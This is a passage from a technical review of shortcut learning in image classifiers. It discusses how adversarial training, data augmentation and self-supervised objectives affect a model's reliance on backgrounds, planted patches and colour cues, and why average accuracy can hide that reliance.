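Against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, dividing the weight between the object and the background lowers the penalty, because the attacker has to divide the budget too. Dividing the weight doesn't help against an ℓ∞ attack, which can change every feature by the full amount. In that case, adversarial training increases reliance on the background only if the background features are larger in scale than the core features. Moayeri and colleagues found this pattern for all three norms in simulations with two core and three spurious features.

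This agrees well with the results for the one-pixel shortcut, which survived an ℓ∞ budget but weakened under ℓ2 budgets. A background covers thousands of values and usually differs strongly from other backgrounds, so neither kind of budget can erase it. Changing half of the values in a 224 × 224 pixel image by 0.3 gives a change with an ℓ2 norm of 82, while a typical large budget for such images is about 5. Adversarial training weakens only the cues that a small change can remove, and most natural backgrounds require a larger change.

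Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half with ℓ2 budgets and half with ℓ∞ budgets. They pasted objects from ImageNet onto other backgrounds and measured how much accuracy fell when the backgrounds were random rather than from the same class. The drop was larger than for standard networks in nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks. For a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the standard version. On Waterbirds, the accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds was also larger for all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ℓ∞ networks, although only the last layer was retrained.

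Another experiment separates reliance on background from a general loss of accuracy. On images with added noise or blur, which leave the background in place, adversarially trained networks kept about the same share of their ImageNet accuracy as standard networks. On ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects taken in people's homes, they kept a smaller share than standard networks did. ObjectNet also shows objects rotated and from unusual viewpoints, so the background may not be the only reason.

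They also showed that a shortcut can help a network resist adversarial attacks. They gave half of the CIFAR-10 classes a slight red tint and the other half a green one, and varied how reliably the tint matched the class. A more reliable tint raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it raised accuracy without an attack. The test images had the same tints as the training images, so high accuracy under attack can come from a cue that later images will lack.

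### Learning without labels

Augmentation has a more central role when networks first learn from unlabelled images, as many do. SimCLR, for example, makes two altered versions of each image and trains the network to match them among versions of other images. A feature can serve as a shortcut here without predicting a class, as long as it identifies the individual image and remains after the alterations.

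Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, gave every image its own random patch in the top left corner, covering a ninth of the picture. They trained a network without labels, then froze it and trained a linear classifier on its features. With the patches, SimCLR's accuracy fell to chance on both datasets, from 70.23% to 10.00% on STL-10, which has photographs in ten classes, and from 15.28% to 0.10% on ImageNet. SimCLR's loss dropped almost to zero once the network had learned to match the patches, just as a supervised network's loss does when the network finds an easy cue for the label.

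The accuracy of a masked autoencoder, which hides parts of a picture and learns to fill them in, hardly changed (55.49% to 56.14% on STL-10). This is because its loss also depends on the other eight ninths of the picture, so even a network that copies the patch perfectly still has to learn what pictures look like. The training objective can therefore matter more than the extent of the cue. Wang and colleagues also tried a whole-image cue, a random colour for each picture of clothing, but they show only example reconstructions for it, so the local and global cues can't be compared on accuracy.

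### What average accuracy hides

Researchers usually choose augmentations by how accurately the trained models classify ordinary test images. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, models trained with Mixup, Cutout and RandAugment scored within 0.2 points of one another on clean CIFAR-10, but their scores after training on one-pixel images ranged from 33% to 71%.

Natural shortcuts can stay hidden because test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so the shortcuts still work most of the time. Suppose the background matches the class in 95% of test images. One network gets 97% of those right but only 60% of the rest, while another gets 95.5% and 90%. Their average accuracies are 95.15% and 95.23%, although the first makes four times as many mistakes when the background is misleading. An augmentation could improve or worsen accuracy on those images by this much without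 anyone noticing. On UrbanCars, for example, CutMix tripled the background gap while average accuracy fell by only one point.

A rise in average accuracy isn't evidence that a model relies less on shortcuts either. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared 209 ImageNet models and found that those with similar overall accuracy also had similar accuracy for each kind of variation, such as unusual backgrounds or textures. Methods meant to improve robustness, including CutMix and AutoAugment, did not significantly change this pattern.

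Testing on images where the cue is missing or misleading requires knowing what the cue is. Dagaev and colleagues suggest treating a high score from a simple model as a warning sign, since it suggests that the task has an easy solution and can be noticed without knowing the cue. They coloured handwritten digits so that the colour indicated the digit, and trained a ResNet-56 and a simple linear classifier on them. The ResNet-56 scored 99.9% on coloured digits and 38.4% on ordinary ones. The linear classifier scored 97.0% on coloured digits, 2.9 points below the ResNet-56. When both models were trained on ordinary digits instead, the gap was 8.8 points. But handwritten digits are easy to recognise, and the linear classifier still scored 90.8% without the planted colour. A high score from a simple model is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that there is one.
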